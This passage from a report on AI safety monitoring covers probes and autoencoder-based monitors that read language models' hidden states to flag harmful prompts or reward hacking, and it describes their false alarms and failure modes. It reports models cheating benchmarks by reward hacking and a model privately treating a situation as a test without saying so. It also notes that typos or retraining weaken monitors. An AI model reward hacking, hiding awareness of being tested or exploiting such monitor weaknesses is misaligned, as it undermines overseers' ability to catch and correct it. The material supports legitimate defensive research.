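After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the probes in six of the seven models flagged the harmless Dolly prompts more often than the harmful HarmBench ones. The probes probably learned to tell questions from instructions, because the harmful training examples were questions and the harmless ones were instructions. HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of instructions, so their prompts would look harmless to these probes.

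A further experiment supports this explanation. Wang, Wei and colleagues replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept their structure, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Probes in three models still flagged 63% to 92% of the altered prompts as harmful. When the researchers paraphrased altered prompts from two of the datasets to change their structure too, the probes flagged 0% to 17% of them.

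Features from sparse autoencoders don't reliably solve the problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes on eight datasets that differed from the training data, three of them in language. Ordinary probes on hidden states generally did better than probes on autoencoder features, though the tasks included judging grammar and logic rather than detecting harm. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a model can answer a question. On familiar data, the best features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. A few features held up better than the probes on one new dataset, but a developer would need examples of the new data to identify them.

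Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports better results in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). It built probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. The researchers found a direction in the hidden states by comparing averages over simple, artificial coding examples. Probes built this way caught cheating that monitors of the models' written reasoning had missed, and they worked well outside their training data.

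The direction also responded strongly to ordinary prose about cheating, such as a passage on computers designed to do well in speed tests. This is good evidence that it represents more than the format of the coding examples. But a monitor may still flag text that only discusses cheating.

Reward hacking is also much more common than requests for help with pathogens. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open models on three benchmarks. At a rate of 50%, about 95% of the alarms from the monitor in the example above would be correct.

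### Monitors that describe hidden states in words

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining networks by breaking them into understandable components. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why the team now prioritizes work that can improve safety sooner, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning could miss more.

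Anthropic already uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text to support its production monitors, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers poorly understand.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present one tool of this kind in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model describes a hidden state in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. When the team audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's hidden states represented the situation as a test but its output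 didn't mention this.

This approach produces a new description for each hidden state, so it avoids giving an expert or neuron one permanent label. The descriptions can still be wrong, since training doesn't directly reward accuracy. The team therefore checked its audit findings with independent methods.

### Tests for a module monitor

A monitor needs testing on harmless text that closely resembles the dangerous text. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on prompts that included harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The probes scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one 88% to 93% of the time, compared with 73% for the best classifier that saw only the text. On prompts from another source, the probes did so 67% to 84% of the time and the classifier 64%.

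At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The false alarm rate would therefore depend on who uses the model. A monitor that seems tolerable for the general public could be useless in a microbiology laboratory, where many legitimate questions sound dangerous.

Developers should also vary the format and language of the test prompts, including in trivial ways. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe to detect malicious messages from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state at the end of the user's message. With the false alarm rate held at 1%, the probe detected 97.4% of malicious messages, but only 85.4% after the researchers added about three small typing errors to each.

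A typo changes the hidden state sharply where it occurs, and most of the effect fades within about ten tokens. Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced the probe's loss from 12 percentage points to 0.9. But when every second word contained a typo, the averaged probe lost 4.5 points, and a probe that used the whole message lost 16.8. A router takes the same kind of hidden state as input, so typos could plausibly disturb an expert monitor too.

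The test should cover whole answers as well as prompts, because similar routing on two prompts doesn't guarantee similar routing on the answers. Longer texts also give a monitor more chances to be wrong. If it checked each token and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would flag about 63% of harmless 1,000-token answers, assuming independent errors. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower this figure, so developers need to measure false alarms per conversation.

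Finally, developers need to repeat the tests after any further training. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to later versions trained as chat or reasoning models. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. The probes still ranked prompts about as well as before, but their thresholds were less reliable. In the reasoning models, they flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 29% to 42% in the base models.

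A monitor tied to one expert can also fail because training such as unlearning can shift hazardous texts to other experts. The monitored expert would then activate less often, and a developer could mistake this for a sign that the model had become safer.
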